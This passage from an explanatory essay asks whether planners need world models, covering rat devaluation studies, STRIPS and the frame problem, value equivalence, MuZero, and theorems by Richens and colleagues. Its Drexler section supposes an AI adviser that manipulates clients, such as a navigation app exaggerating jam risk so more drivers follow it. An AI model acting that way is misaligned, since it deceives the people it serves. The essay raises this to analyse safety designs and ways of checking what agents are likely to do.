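Continued pressing doesn't prove that a rat has no forecast, either. In *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) trained sixteen thirsty rats to perform two actions in a row for sugar water. Eight received lithium chloride, which made them ill, right after a session with the sugar water. The other eight received it six hours later, too late to put them off the sugar water. The next day, with no sugar water available, the first group performed the second action less than the other group did, but the first action just as often. In a further experiment, rats that had tasted the sugar water again after the illness cut back on the first action too. A rat may therefore know what an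 action leads to and still keep doing it because it hasn't yet learned that the result has become unpleasant.

The evidence from people is weaker. Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues found in 2009 that volunteers who had trained for three days kept pressing for a food after eating their fill of it, while those who had trained for one day pressed less. Three later attempts to repeat this failed. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) used money instead of food and devalued one of two rewards by turning it into a loss. Among its 107 participants, three days of training produced no more habitual responding than one. Participants who kept responding for the devalued reward were more likely to have misunderstood the instructions about it, which suggests that they were still pursuing something they wanted. Other experiments have found habits in people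 who had to respond very quickly, but the same people acted on their goals when they had more time.

Something similar may hold for rats. Nelson describes an experiment by Etienne Coutureau and Simon Killcross, who temporarily switched off the infralimbic cortex, a region at the front of the brain, in rats that had long been trained to press a lever for food. The rats' pressing once again depended on whether they wanted the food. This suggests that they had known what the lever produced even while they pressed it without using that knowledge.

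## The case that a planner need forecast only what its score depends on

A third view is that a planner needs to forecast only the things that could change how it ranks plans. A route planner that scores roads by travel time has to predict traffic jams but can ignore traffic noise. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, makes the similar point that a model of the atmosphere has to capture what matters for forecasting the weather, not every detail of the air. Planning programs relied on this idea long before anyone stated it mathematically.

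### Actions as lists of changes

STRIPS, the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver, planned for a robot that moved around and pushed boxes. Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, represent a situation as a list of facts, such as "the robot is at b". They describe each action by its preconditions, which must hold before the robot can perform it, and by the facts it removes from the list and adds to it. Pushing box B from place b to place c could have this description:

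- Preconditions: the robot is at b, and box B is at b.
- Delete: the robot is at b; box B is at b.
- Add: the robot is at c; box B is at c.

To predict the result of an action, STRIPS deletes and adds the facts listed for that action and leaves all the others as they were. This is an explicit forecast, but it covers only a few of what may be thousands of facts. STRIPS also doesn't have to predict the results of every action the robot could take, because it compares the present situation with the goal and looks for actions that would reduce the difference. If the robot can't yet perform such an action, meeting its preconditions becomes a new goal.

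### Three questions about what the lists leave out

Descriptions like these raise three well-known problems, which Winslett (1988) phrases as questions. Which facts stay true when someone performs an action (the *frame problem*)? Which facts must change (the *ramification problem*)? When is it reasonable to assume that an action will succeed (the *qualification problem*)?

The frame problem comes from formal logic. Suppose one rule states that painting a chair blue makes it blue, and another that moving it to the garden puts it in the garden. If someone paints the chair and then moves it, it does not follow from these rules that the chair is still blue, because neither rules out that moving a chair changes its color. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* points out that adding rules for everything each action leaves unchanged would take almost M × N rules for M actions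 and N properties, or close to 2,000 for 20 actions and 100 properties. STRIPS avoids these rules by assuming that whatever an action's description does not mention stays the same. Logicians found this assumption hard to express because it has exceptions that nobody can list in advance (someone might move the chair into a vat of paint), but they now have workable solutions.

Ramifications are the indirect effects that an action's description omits. If a robot takes a cup from a cupboard and there is a spoon in the cup, the spoon moves too. A program that lists the spoon's position as a separate fact will still list it as in the cupboard. Nilsson and Fikes dealt with part of this problem by recording which facts depend on which others. If a program has worked out from the positions of two boxes that they are next to each other, it stops relying on that conclusion once either box moves.

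Thielscher's *Causality and the Qualification Problem* describes qualifications as conditions that are unlikely to occur but may prevent an action from succeeding. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, gave the example of crossing a river in a rowboat. The oars and rowlocks must be present, unbroken and the right size for each other, and anyone can think of further requirements.

Ramifications and qualifications affect a plan's score differently. A robot making tea can be wrong about the spoon without harming its plan, unless a later step needs the spoon. But if an oar is broken, the crossing fails, which changes any score that depends on reaching the other side. A planner that scores plans by their chance of success therefore cannot ignore qualifications altogether, though it can cover many of them with a single estimate, such as "this crossing fails one time in a hundred".

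The harder question is how a planner can tell what is relevant. When a robot takes a cup out of a cupboard to make tea, it needs to know that it can now fill the cup, while a robot cleaning the cupboard needs to know that it can now reach the shelf underneath. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that anything about a situation could in principle be relevant, so a planner cannot decide in advance what to ignore. The AI researcher Drew McDermott replied that people also overlook consequences of what they do. Fodor answered that this does not explain how to decide what to ignore. The claim that a planner needs only the relevant forecasts could still be true if Fodor is right, but it is of little practical use without a way to identify those forecasts. One way is to learn from experience what affects the score.

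### Models that give the same values

*Value equivalence* gives an exact account of when a model's omissions do no harm. Its definition uses the *Bellman update*, a calculation that looks one step ahead. Let v be a function that gives every state a number, such as a guess at the reward still to come. For a policy π, the Bellman update computes a new number for each state s:

(T_π v)(s) = average of [ r(s, a) + γ v(s′) ]

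The average is over the actions a that the policy may choose in s and the next states s′ that may follow. As in Q-learning, r is the reward and γ is the discount factor. Here a model supplies the probabilities of all possible next states, whereas Q-learning uses a next state that the learner has reached. Repeating the update brings the numbers closer and closer to the policy's true values, whatever the starting numbers.

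In *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Grimm, Barreto and colleagues call two models value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if both models give the same Bellman updates for every policy and function in those sets, even if the models differ in every other way.

Take the bridge road and the 28-minute ring road again. Suppose one model tracks traffic and noise, while the other tracks only traffic and treats the street by the bridge as always quiet. They give these probabilities for a morning on the bridge road:

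| Bridge and street | Minutes | Traffic-and-noise model | Traffic-only model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, quiet | 20 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Clear, noisy | 20 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Jammed, quiet | 50 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Jammed, noisy | 50 | 0.2 | 0 |

Let v be the travel time in minutes, so lower is better. With no discounting and no other costs, the update for "take the bridge road" is the average of v. This is 26 minutes in both models, because the probability of a jam is 0.2 in both. Both therefore rank the bridge road above the ring road, although the traffic-only model is wrong about the noise on 40% of mornings.

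Now suppose the city adds 10 minutes to the score whenever a driver takes the bridge road on a noisy morning. The ring road passes no houses, so its score stays at 28. In the traffic-and-noise model, the bridge road's score rises to 26 + 0.4 × 10 = 30, which puts the ring road first. The traffic-only model still gives 26 and ranks the bridge road first. If the penalty were less than 5 minutes, both models would rank the bridge road first. A planner can therefore leave out even something its score counts, if doing so doesn't change the ranking.

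Grimm, Barreto and colleagues prove a general result that covers this example in *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021). If part of the state makes no difference to the value of any policy, a model can predict anything about that part and still lead to the best policy. If only travel time counts, a model in which the street is always noisy would be as good for planning as one in which it is always quiet.

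### How new goals narrow the choice of models

A model can also be wrong about traffic and still predict the right average travel time. Suppose a third model predicts that the bridge road is slow every morning and always takes 26 minutes. This model is as good as the true probabilities for a driver who wants the lowest average time, but not for one whose train leaves in half an hour. It predicts that both roads will always get that driver there on time, but a driver who takes the bridge road will miss one train in five.

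If the bridge road can only be clear, slow or jammed, the only model that gives both the right average time and the right chance of catching the train is the exact one, with probabilities of 0.8 for clear, 0 for slow and 0.2 for jammed. Adding the second goal rules out the other models that give the right average time.

Grimm and colleagues showed in 2020 that this happens in general. As the sets of policies and functions grow, fewer models are value equivalent to the real environment, until only an exact model remains. They also gave an upper limit on how freely the remaining models can vary. In an environment with 10 states, 4 actions and known rewards, a model has 10 × 4 × 9 = 360 probabilities that can vary freely, because the ten probabilities for each state and action must add up to 1. If none of the m policies is a weighted combination of the others, and the same is true of the k functions,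 at most 10 × (40 − mk) free quantities remain. With four policies that between them try every action in every state, five functions leave at most 200, and ten functions leave none. A single policy would leave up to 300 even with ten functions, because it provides too little information about the actions it does not choose.

A model that gives correct updates for two functions also gives them for any weighted sum of the two, so adding such a sum doesn't require a better model. For example, a model that handles both average time and the chance of catching the train can also serve a driver who wants some balance between them.

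The 2021 paper examines what a planner needs if its rewards never change. *Proper value equivalence* requires a model to give the correct value for each policy in a chosen set, but not to be correct about functions that aren't any policy's value. In general, many models meet this condition even when the set includes every possible policy, and planning with any of those models gives a policy that is best in the real environment. The push towards an exact model therefore comes from having to plan for new scores, which theorems about planners with many goals assume.

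Even for fixed rewards, the guarantee requires the model to be right about every deterministic policy, meaning one that always chooses the same action in a given state. A policy that developers leave out may be the only best one, and the model may underrate it. A planner can ignore many facts about the world, but to be sure of finding the best plan, it may have to estimate the value of many plans it will never use.

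Leaving things out can also help when a model is too small to represent everything. Grimm and colleagues proved in 2020 that training such a model to match observed events as closely as possible may miss a model of the same size that is exact for the planner's purpose. A small traffic model trained this way might use its capacity on noise and predict jams badly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the alternative as "task-relevant misspecification", in which the model gets values right even where it mispredicts what an observer would see.

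### Planning with MuZero

MuZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, shows that a planner can work well with a model of this kind. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, describe three parts, each of which uses a neural network:

1. The representation function turns what the program observes, such as a Go board or a game screen, into a list of numbers called a hidden state.
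2. The dynamics function takes a hidden state and a possible action, and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state.
3. The prediction function takes a hidden state and returns a value estimate and a policy, which gives each action a probability.

MuZero chooses an action with *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds a tree of possible action sequences from the present hidden state. In each round, the search moves down the tree, tending to choose actions that have high estimated values, that the policy gives a high probability or that it has rarely tried. It then adds a new hidden state at the end of the path and uses that state's estimated value to update the estimates along the path. After 800 rounds in a board game, or 50 in an Atari game, MuZero picks an action based on how often the search tried each one.

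To train the model, the developers run it through five consecutive actions from recorded play. They adjust the networks so that the predicted rewards match those in the recording, the predicted values match later results, and the predicted policies match those the search produced at the time. This training doesn't require a hidden state to contain enough information to rebuild the board or screen.

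MuZero matched the superhuman play of DeepMind's earlier program AlphaZero in chess, shogi and Go, even though only AlphaZero was given the rules. It also set a record for average performance across 57 Atari games. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) still presents it as an example of a model that predicts what planning needs without reconstructing observations.

MuZero forecasts rewards and values several steps ahead for particular sequences of actions. But an observer may be unable to tell from its hidden state which pieces are where. A person who asked it for a chess plan could see the recommended moves and an estimate of who will win, which is less than Karnofsky wanted a tool to show.

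How much these forecasts help depends on the game. In Go, searching with MuZero's model worked as well as searching with the exact rules, even when each search ran for ten seconds instead of the roughly 0.1 seconds in training. In Atari games, more search helped only slightly, up to about 100 rounds, and MuZero played well even when it followed its policy without searching. Search still seems to matter during training. When Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced MuZero's training method with a form of Q-learning and removed the search, it learned Ms. Pac-Man more slowly and ended with a much lower score.

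### How well MuZero judges unfamiliar plans

Grimm and colleagues (2021) argue that training MuZero indirectly pushes its model towards proper value equivalence. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) tested how close the model gets. They trained 30 MuZero agents to balance a pole on a cart, 30 to land a simulated spacecraft and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout. For many action sequences, they compared the total reward the model predicted with the total the actions would actually bring.

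The predictions were almost perfect over a few steps when MuZero followed its usual policy, but the errors grew as the sequences got longer or less typical of how MuZero played. In the pole and spacecraft tasks, models from early in training were badly wrong about the policies that the same agents would learn later. This limits how much a planner can improve by searching ahead, because a deeper search won't find a good policy if the model gives it a low value.

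He and colleagues then removed the learned policy's influence on the search, so that it could explore all actions freely, and estimated the value of each position by playing random moves inside the model. This search worked with exact models. With MuZero's models, it failed completely in Breakout and the spacecraft task, and in the pole task it did much worse than with the exact model. Results improved when the learned policy guided the search. The researchers attribute this to the policy keeping the search near familiar actions, where the model is more accurate.

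These were small tasks without chance events, and the result does not contradict MuZero's success in Go, where the learned policy guided the search. But it does show that training a model to predict values does not guarantee value equivalence, even for the policy that produced the training data. This would matter in a planning tool because users who disagree with a recommendation may ask about a plan of their own, and the more unusual that plan is, the less they can rely on the tool's estimate.

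More recently, Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) proved in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* that MuZero's loss and others like it, as normally used, do not always lead to the correct model and values, and they proposed corrections. The bridge road shows one way such a loss can go wrong. Suppose training compares one predicted travel time with one observed time each morning and penalizes the square of the difference. A model that always predicts 26 minutes gets an average penalty of 0.8 × 6² + 0.2 × 24² = 144. A model that randomly predicts 20 or 50 minutes with the right probabilities gets 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 30² = 288, because its prediction often fails to match that morning's traffic. Training would therefore favor the first model, even though it never predicts a jam.

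That model is good enough for a driver who cares only about average time. Voelcker and colleagues similarly show that models without randomness can be enough to predict accurate values, but they find that learning the correct probabilities is still better.

### How far ahead a planner must look

A planner can also limit its forecasts in time. A* search and MuZero both stop looking ahead at some point and estimate the value of what comes after. MuZero also searches again before each decision, starting from the latest observation. Engineers use a related method called *model predictive control*. As Zhu describes it, the controller plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first, and then plans again with updated information. If its forecast of the fifth step was wrong, it has four chances to correct the plan before that step arrives.

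An open-loop plan has no such chances. Suppose a driver will pass ten junctions, and at each one roadworks have closed one of two streets. A planner at home can predict which street is open with 90% accuracy, independently for each junction. If it prints a full list of turns, the chance that every turn is possible is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. To raise this to 90%, it would have to predict each junction with about 99% accuracy. A self-driving car on the same trip can see which street is open when it reaches each junction, so it may not need to predict any of the closures.

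The planner could instead write a simple policy, such as "take whichever street is open". It would no longer have to predict which street is closed at each junction, but it would still have to foresee that streets might be closed and that the driver will be able to see the closures. For a long project, the planner would have to think of many such possibilities and write a response to each.

This difference matters for the choice between tools and agents, because having someone else carry out the plan can increase how much the planner has to predict. Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972) describe a robot for which STRIPS made the plan and a separate program, PLANEX, supervised its execution. With a tool, the users supervise execution. If they can easily go back to the tool whenever something changes, as drivers do with a navigation app, it can leave later steps open much as an agent would. If they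 can't, because the plan is for a remote expedition or a contract that others have already signed, the tool has to anticipate more.

Feedback doesn't always let a planner look less far ahead. A driver about to join a motorway with no filling station for 200 kilometers has to think about fuel now, because running out halfway is hard to fix. A planner can postpone a forecast only if it will still have good options when the missing information arrives.

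### Bounded planning tasks

Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made limited planning part of a proposal for safe AI. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) argues that separate systems with narrow tasks could provide highly capable AI services without a single general agent. His main example of planning is engineering design, which uses limited materials, time and money to reach goals limited in space, time and value. The core of his design system proposes candidate designs, simulates them and scores the results. It therefore makes explicit forecasts, but only within the limits of its task.

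Drexler expects these limits to help with safety. If distant or far-future effects add nothing to the score, the system has no reason to aim for them. Developers who optimize the system to use less computing will also tend to remove any ability to model things outside its task, which leaves it less able to come up with harmful plans that work in unexpected ways.

Drexler applies similar reasoning to advice. An adviser optimized for what happens after it gives its advice benefits from predicting and influencing whether the client will follow it. A navigation app of this kind might exaggerate the risk of a jam so that more drivers take the road it recommends. Drexler proposes optimizing advice for what would happen *if* the client followed it. The score then doesn't depend on how likely the client is to follow the advice, so the adviser gains nothing from manipulating the client. This responds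 to Nesov's worry about planners whose scores depend on how people react to a plan. But Drexler warns that competition may still favor systems whose advice is appealing instead of good.

Other parts of his proposal require broader forecasts. He wants advisers to offer several options and show the expected costs, benefits and risks of each, because people's preferences may not fit a single formula. Grimm and colleagues' result implies that each additional quantity a model must get right can rule out models that would otherwise be adequate. A tool that leaves the choice to its users may therefore need a more accurate model than one that maximizes a single number.

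Drexler also wants scores to include a penalty for unintended effects on people. To apply that penalty while it compares designs, the system needs some way to predict those effects, which is in tension with removing its ability to model anything outside its task. His proposal partly addresses this by having other systems predict what people are likely to object to and report a plan's risks and possible failures. The planner could then remain narrow, but the other systems would need to predict the effects it leaves out.

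## Whether competence at many goals forces a planner to hold a world model

A planner with one fixed score can leave much of the world out of its model, but under value equivalence it can leave out less as its goals multiply. That argument assumes the planner has a model and concerns how good the model must be. Other theorems start from a system's behavior and show what information it must contain if it does well, so they also apply to systems that nobody designed to have a world model.

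### The good regulator theorem

The oldest of these results comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) consider a regulator that responds to the state of a system, as a control tower responds to the planes around an airport. The state and the response together produce an outcome. They define successful regulation as making the entropy of the outcome as low as possible. Entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are, and is zero if the same outcome always occurs.

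If an optimal regulator sometimes gave one response to a state and sometimes another, and the two led to different outcomes, it could lower the entropy of the outcomes by always giving the response whose outcome is more common overall. But an optimal regulator already makes that entropy as low as possible, so all its responses to a given state must lead to the same outcome. Using only one of them would not change the outcomes, so the simplest optimal regulator has one fixed response to each state. Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system because its responses are a function of the system's states.

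Conant and Ashby's result is much weaker than their title suggests. They note that a more complicated regulator can do equally well without being a model. The function that maps the system's state to the regulator's action can also be constant. Suppose a driver hears each morning whether the bridge has jammed. Taking the 20-minute bridge road on clear mornings and the 28-minute ring road on the others gives an average of 21.6 minutes, but the time varies. Always taking the ring road gives 28 minutes every day. By Conant and Ashby's definitions, the driver who ignores the traffic is the good regulator, because the travel time has zero entropy, and is also a model of the traffic, because a constant function still counts as a mapping.

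In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), AI alignment researcher John Wentworth objects that a regulator that merely copies the state it sees would also count as a model. Wentworth repairs the theorem by making the regulator store information before it knows what the information is for. The regulator first receives evidence about the system and keeps a summary. It then learns which of several "games" it has to play and must choose an action using only the summary and the game.

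Suppose a planner reads a weather report in the evening and can keep only a short note about it. In the morning it must choose between route A, which takes 30 minutes if the bridge is open and 60 if it is closed, and route B, which always takes 40. The note can then be a single letter, A or B. But if the planner learns only in the morning how long route B will take, and this could be anything from 30 to 60 minutes, a single letter is no longer enough. Two reports that imply different chances of an open bridge will favor different routes for some of these times, so they need different notes. The shortest note that works therefore encodes the chance that the bridge is open and nothing else from the report, since reports that imply the same chance always favor the same route.

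Wentworth proves this in general. If the regulator always acts optimally, stores as little as it can, and faces games varied enough that every difference in the probabilities matters, its summary is equivalent to the probabilities it should assign to the system's states. The limit on storage is essential because a planner with unlimited memory could keep the whole weather report and would not have to extract anything from it in the evening.

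### How many rankings pin down a probability

Wentworth's planner faces a changing route B, and an observer can use the same changes to find out what a planner assumes. Route A, which averages 60 − 30p minutes if the bridge is open with probability p, beats a route B of t minutes when p is above (60 − t)/30:

| Route B takes | Route A is better if p is above |
|---|---|
| 35 minutes | 5/6 |
| 40 minutes | 2/3 |
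| 45 minutes | 1/2 |

Suppose p is 0.75. A planner that ranks the routes correctly will recommend route A when route B takes 40 or 45 minutes, and route B when it takes 35. The observer then knows that p lies between 2/3 and 5/6. Asking about 37 and 38 minutes narrows the range to between 0.733 and 0.767. If the observer can set route B's time freely, each question can halve the remaining range, and ten questions locate p to within 0.001.

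The planner doesn't have to be perfect. If it always recommends a route whose average time is within one minute of the best, each threshold shifts by at most 1/30, so the observer can still find p to within about that amount. But the observer must know how long route B takes. In most real problems nobody knows the exact value of any option, so an observer needs something else to compare against.

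### The theorem of Richens and colleagues

In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind prove a theorem about agents that receive a goal and choose actions one at a time. The theorem assumes that the world has finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities, and that the agent always sees which state it is in. The agent must also have at least two actions to choose from and be able to get from any state to any other through some series of actions.

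The simplest goals are to reach one of a set of states now, at the next step or eventually. A longer goal is a sequence of these, and its depth n is the number of sub-goals in the sequence. Goals can also include alternatives, such as when a maintenance robot has to either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. To do well, the robot has to judge which is more likely to work.

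The failure rate δ measures competence relative to the best possible policy. On every goal of depth n or less, the agent must succeed at least (1 − δ) times as often as that policy would. If the best policy reaches a goal half the time, an agent with δ = 0.2 must reach it at least 40% of the time. The theorem states that such an agent's choices determine an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

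|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

To see how the proof works, let P be the chance that a driver who tries the bridge gets across. An observer gives the driver a goal with two options:

1. Sound the horn, then try the bridge 25 times and get across at most k times.
2. Flash the lights, then try the bridge 25 times and get across more than k times.

After each attempt the driver returns to the start, however long that takes. Nothing the driver does affects how often the attempts succeed, so the only real decision is which option to bet on, and the first action reveals it. If P is 0.8, the chances are:

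| k | At most k crossings | More than k crossings |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| 19 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| 20 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| 21 | 0.77 | 0.23 |

As the observer raises k, a perfect driver switches from flashing the lights to sounding the horn at k = 20. Dividing 20 by the 25 attempts gives 0.8, the true probability. The observer can work this out from the repeated attempts alone, without comparing them to an option of known worth. Each attempt counts as two sub-goals, one for returning to try the bridge and one for the result, and the horn or lights add another, so this goal has depth 51.

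Now suppose the driver has a failure rate of 0.4, so the chosen option must be at least 60% as likely to succeed as the better one. At k = 18 and k = 21 the worse option falls far short of this, but at 19 and 20 the driver may choose either. The switch can therefore come at 19, 20 or 21, so the observer's estimate will be 0.76, 0.80 or 0.84. In this case, the observer can estimate the probability quite accurately even from a rather poor planner. The general formula gives a looser bound, allowing an error of about 0.10.

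For P = 0.5 and a perfect agent, the formula gives a maximum error of 0.10 at depth 51 and 0.05 at depth 201, so halving the error takes goals about four times as deep. A failure rate of 0.5 makes the maximum error about 1.4 times as large.

Richens and colleagues conclude that any agent that can handle long and varied goals must have learned a world model. The theorem makes no assumption about how developers built or trained the agent, so it covers model-free systems too. They also suggest that people could extract a model from a capable agent and use it to check what the agent is likely to do. For a tool that shows only its plans, this could recover some of the forecasts that Karnofsky wanted users to see. Extracting the model could take many questions. A world with 20 states and 5 actions has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transition probabilities, and at 25 attempts per goal, estimating each probability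 would take about five well-chosen questions.

### Rare outcomes

For rare events, the formula's error bound is small in absolute terms but can be large relative to the events' probabilities. If P is 0.001 and n is 51, a perfect agent's choices determine P only to within about 0.006, which is six times P. Reducing the bound to 0.001 would require goals of depth about 2,000.

Suppose a driver has an accident on one bridge crossing in a thousand. The chance of 25 crossings without an accident is 97.5%, so a planner asked to bet on "no accidents" or "at least one" should bet on none. It should make the same bet at any accident rate from zero to 2.7% per crossing. A planner that knows about the risk and one that treats accidents as impossible would therefore bet the same way, so we can't use these goals to tell them apart. Richens and colleagues similarly note that an agent with a limited goal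 depth or a nonzero failure rate may need to know only the more common transitions.

A planner can also ignore the accident and still score well by the theorem's measure. If a safe route always succeeds, a planner that sends the driver over the bridge 25 times still succeeds 97.5% as often, which is within a failure rate of 0.03. Every missed goal counts equally in the theorem, so an accident that ruins the driver's life counts no more than a wrong turn. The theorem also assumes that the agent can always get back to any state, which rules out fatal accidents.

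### Goals that end at the next step

The formula is undefined at depth 1 because it divides by n − 1. Richens and colleagues therefore proved a second theorem about agents whose goals must be met at the next step. Such an agent only needs to pick the action with the highest chance of leading to a target state. Its choices put no limits on the transition probabilities, even if it always chooses perfectly.

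The proof uses a world in which every action has the same effects. All choices are then equally good whatever the probabilities are, so we can't infer the probabilities from the agent's choices. Where actions have different effects, an agent's preference for one action over another shows that the first is at least as likely to reach the target, but not whether the chances are 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1.

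In the example of routes A and B, single choices revealed p because the observer knew how long route B would take. Similarly, if an observer knows that one action reaches the target with probability 0.8 and the planner prefers another, the observer can infer that the preferred action's chance is at least 0.8. So an observer may still be able to recover forecasts from a planner that only makes immediate choices, if some of its options have known odds.

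### The 20-state experiment

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their method in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement, with ten agents for each amount. The researchers then gave the agents either-or goals and estimated the transition probabilities from their choices alone.

With 10,000 steps of experience, the average error was 0.066 for goals up to depth 10, 0.034 for depth 50 and 0.031 for depth 200, after which it stopped falling. With 500 steps, the error stayed above 0.15 at every depth. The remaining errors probably come from the agents' limited experience. In 10,000 steps an agent tries each action in each state about 100 times, and estimating a probability of 0.2 from 100 tries gives an average error of about 0.03.

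The method worked although every agent failed completely at some of the goals, which the theorem does not allow. The experiment did not test whether a model-free learner would contain a model, because each agent estimated an explicit world model from its steps and used it to choose its actions. The results show that an observer can recover an existing model without looking inside the agent, which is useful but less surprising than finding a model in a model-free learner.

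### Random choices and hidden states

The theorem assumes that agents never choose at random and always see the state they are in. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions, with some trade-offs.

For an agent that chooses at random, the result holds only if the failure rate is below 0.5. A driver who tosses a coin to decide between the horn and the lights succeeds half the time for every value of k, because one of the two options always comes true. This is at least half as good as the best policy, yet the driver knows nothing about the bridge. Below 0.5, the agent has to favor the better option whenever one is clearly better, and the observer can see where its preference changes. The error still shrinks as goals get deeper, but the guarantee is weaker than for agents that don't choose at random.

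The result for hidden states is stranger, because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes shows that after the horn or lights, the driver can do as well as possible by moving at random, since there is no deadline and random moves eventually lead back to the bridge as often as necessary. The agent only has to know which option is the better bet, and needs no skill at finding its way or noticing when it has succeeded.

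Cifuentes describes two changes that could undo this. One is to define goals by what the agent observes. If all states look alike, an agent can be perfect at such goals without knowing any transition probability. The other is to reward speed, since wandering at random would then no longer be the best policy.

Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. With 25 attempts, the horn-or-lights goal covers all of the roughly 34 million possible sequences of successes and failures. His goals need only two sequences each, such as "get across seven times in a row" and "fail once". If P is 0.8, the first has a probability of 0.21 and the second 0.20, so a perfect planner bets on the seven crossings. Eight crossings in a row have a probability of only 0.17, so it then bets on the failure. These two choices alone show that P lies between 0.796 and 0.812.

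### Competence in pieces

Deeper goals reveal more, but they are harder to be competent at. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that choose each action from the goal and the present state alone, with no randomness. It proves that if such an agent is imperfect, then for any failure rate below 1 there is some goal on which it does worse than that rate allows.

Small faults can compound with repetition. Suppose an agent uses an action that works 72% of the time when the best available action works 80% of the time. Its chance of success on a single attempt is 90% of the best possible, but on a goal that requires 22 successes in a row, its chance is only about 10% of the best possible, because 0.9²² is roughly 0.1.

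Richens and colleagues note that, under their formula, deep enough goals would reveal the probabilities to any desired precision for any fixed failure rate below 1. But an imperfect agent of the kind Lu and colleagues study can't keep its failure rate fixed as goals get deeper. A driver who thinks the chance of crossing is 0.72 when it is 0.8 will switch from the lights to the horn near 72% of the attempts, however many attempts the goal includes.

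Lu and colleagues propose checking an agent one transition at a time. In each question, the agent chooses between exactly r successes in N attempts and exactly r + 1. The second is more likely when P is above (r + 1)/(N + 1), so with 25 attempts the thresholds are 1/26 apart. If P is 0.8, a perfect agent chooses 20 successes over 19 and 20 over 21, which places P between 20/26 and 21/26, or about 0.77 and 0.81. Taking the midpoint as the estimate gives an error of at most 0.02. With Richens and colleagues' formula, the bound is 0.08 for the same number of attempts. The agent's failure rate on these questions must be below 0.5, and the maximum error grows as the failure rate rises.

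The method certifies a transition if the true probability lies within the range that the agent's choices imply, so someone must already have a good estimate of that probability, from a simulator or past records. Users can learn from certification which steps of a plan they can trust the planner to understand, but they don't get a new forecast from it.

Lu and colleagues also prove that choices alone cannot replace this outside check. If an agent does badly at a set of goals, there is an imaginary world in which the same choices would be good. An observer who assumed that the agent was competent could infer that world instead of the real one. A passenger who tries to work out when the bridge jams from a card on a taxi's dashboard that reads "ring road after 7:30" takes the same risk, because the card would look just as sensible if its author were wrong about the traffic.

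In one of their experiments, an agent planned routes through a maze of 625 cells using a model it had built from limited experience. When the researchers put a key and a door at transitions they had certified, the agent consistently fetched the key and reached the door. When they put a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification, it moved erratically and often got stuck in loops. This difference is expected, because certification had already compared the agent's choices with the true probabilities. Still, it shows that the same planner can be reliable in one part of its world and unreliable in another.

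### Holding a forecast and using it

Richens and colleagues state that their theorem proves that a world model exists in an agent's policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. Suppose a driver has 26 cards for the bridge goals, one for each k from 0 to 25, each reading "horn" or "lights". A driver who follows them does as well as possible without computing anything. An observer can still find P by looking for the card where the advice changes. Whoever wrote the cards may have known P, but a Q-learner could also have produced them by practicing each goal separately. It would store each option's chance of success at each k, but no description of the bridge.

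So forecasts can be recovered from a system that becomes competent at enough goals, even if its training was model-free. This constrains what the system must have learned and limits what a planner can do with values alone. But like the argument from rankings, it does not establish Karnofsky's assumption.

A model that can be recovered from an agent may also contain very little, as a newer version of the good regulator theorem shows. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) count an agent as a good regulator if, from a suitable start, it can stay within acceptable conditions indefinitely, as a thermostat might keep a room between 19 and 25 °C. They prove that an observer can always interpret such an agent as having beliefs about its environment and updating them as it senses more. But the interpretation depends partly on the observer's choices,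 and the beliefs may be trivial. A driver who always takes the ring road and always arrives within half an hour could be interpreted as believing only that the traffic might be anything.

The theorem of Richens and colleagues is harder to satisfy trivially, because its method recovers the true probabilities and not just some consistent set of beliefs. They add that if an agent is competent only when judged by its own model, which may be wrong, the same method recovers that model. This might be the more valuable result for users of a planning tool, because they could then compare the tool's assumptions with what they know.

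### What the assumptions leave out

The agent in the theorem must forecast the whole world only because it must handle goals about any part of the state. If the state includes the noise on each street, some of the goals will be about noise, and an agent that is competent at them must be able to predict it. The theorem gives no reason to expect a noise forecast from an agent whose goals are all about travel time. The theorem therefore supports the view that planners must forecast what their scores depend on.

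The proof uses goals that few people will ever give a planner, such as getting at most 20 successes in 25 attempts. Richens and colleagues point out that it needs only a small number of these goals for each transition, and they expect that many other sets of goals would work. That is plausible, given how Cifuentes simplified the goals, but nobody has shown that the goals people ordinarily give planners would work. A planner could be excellent at ordinary goals and still be poor at the ones in the proof.

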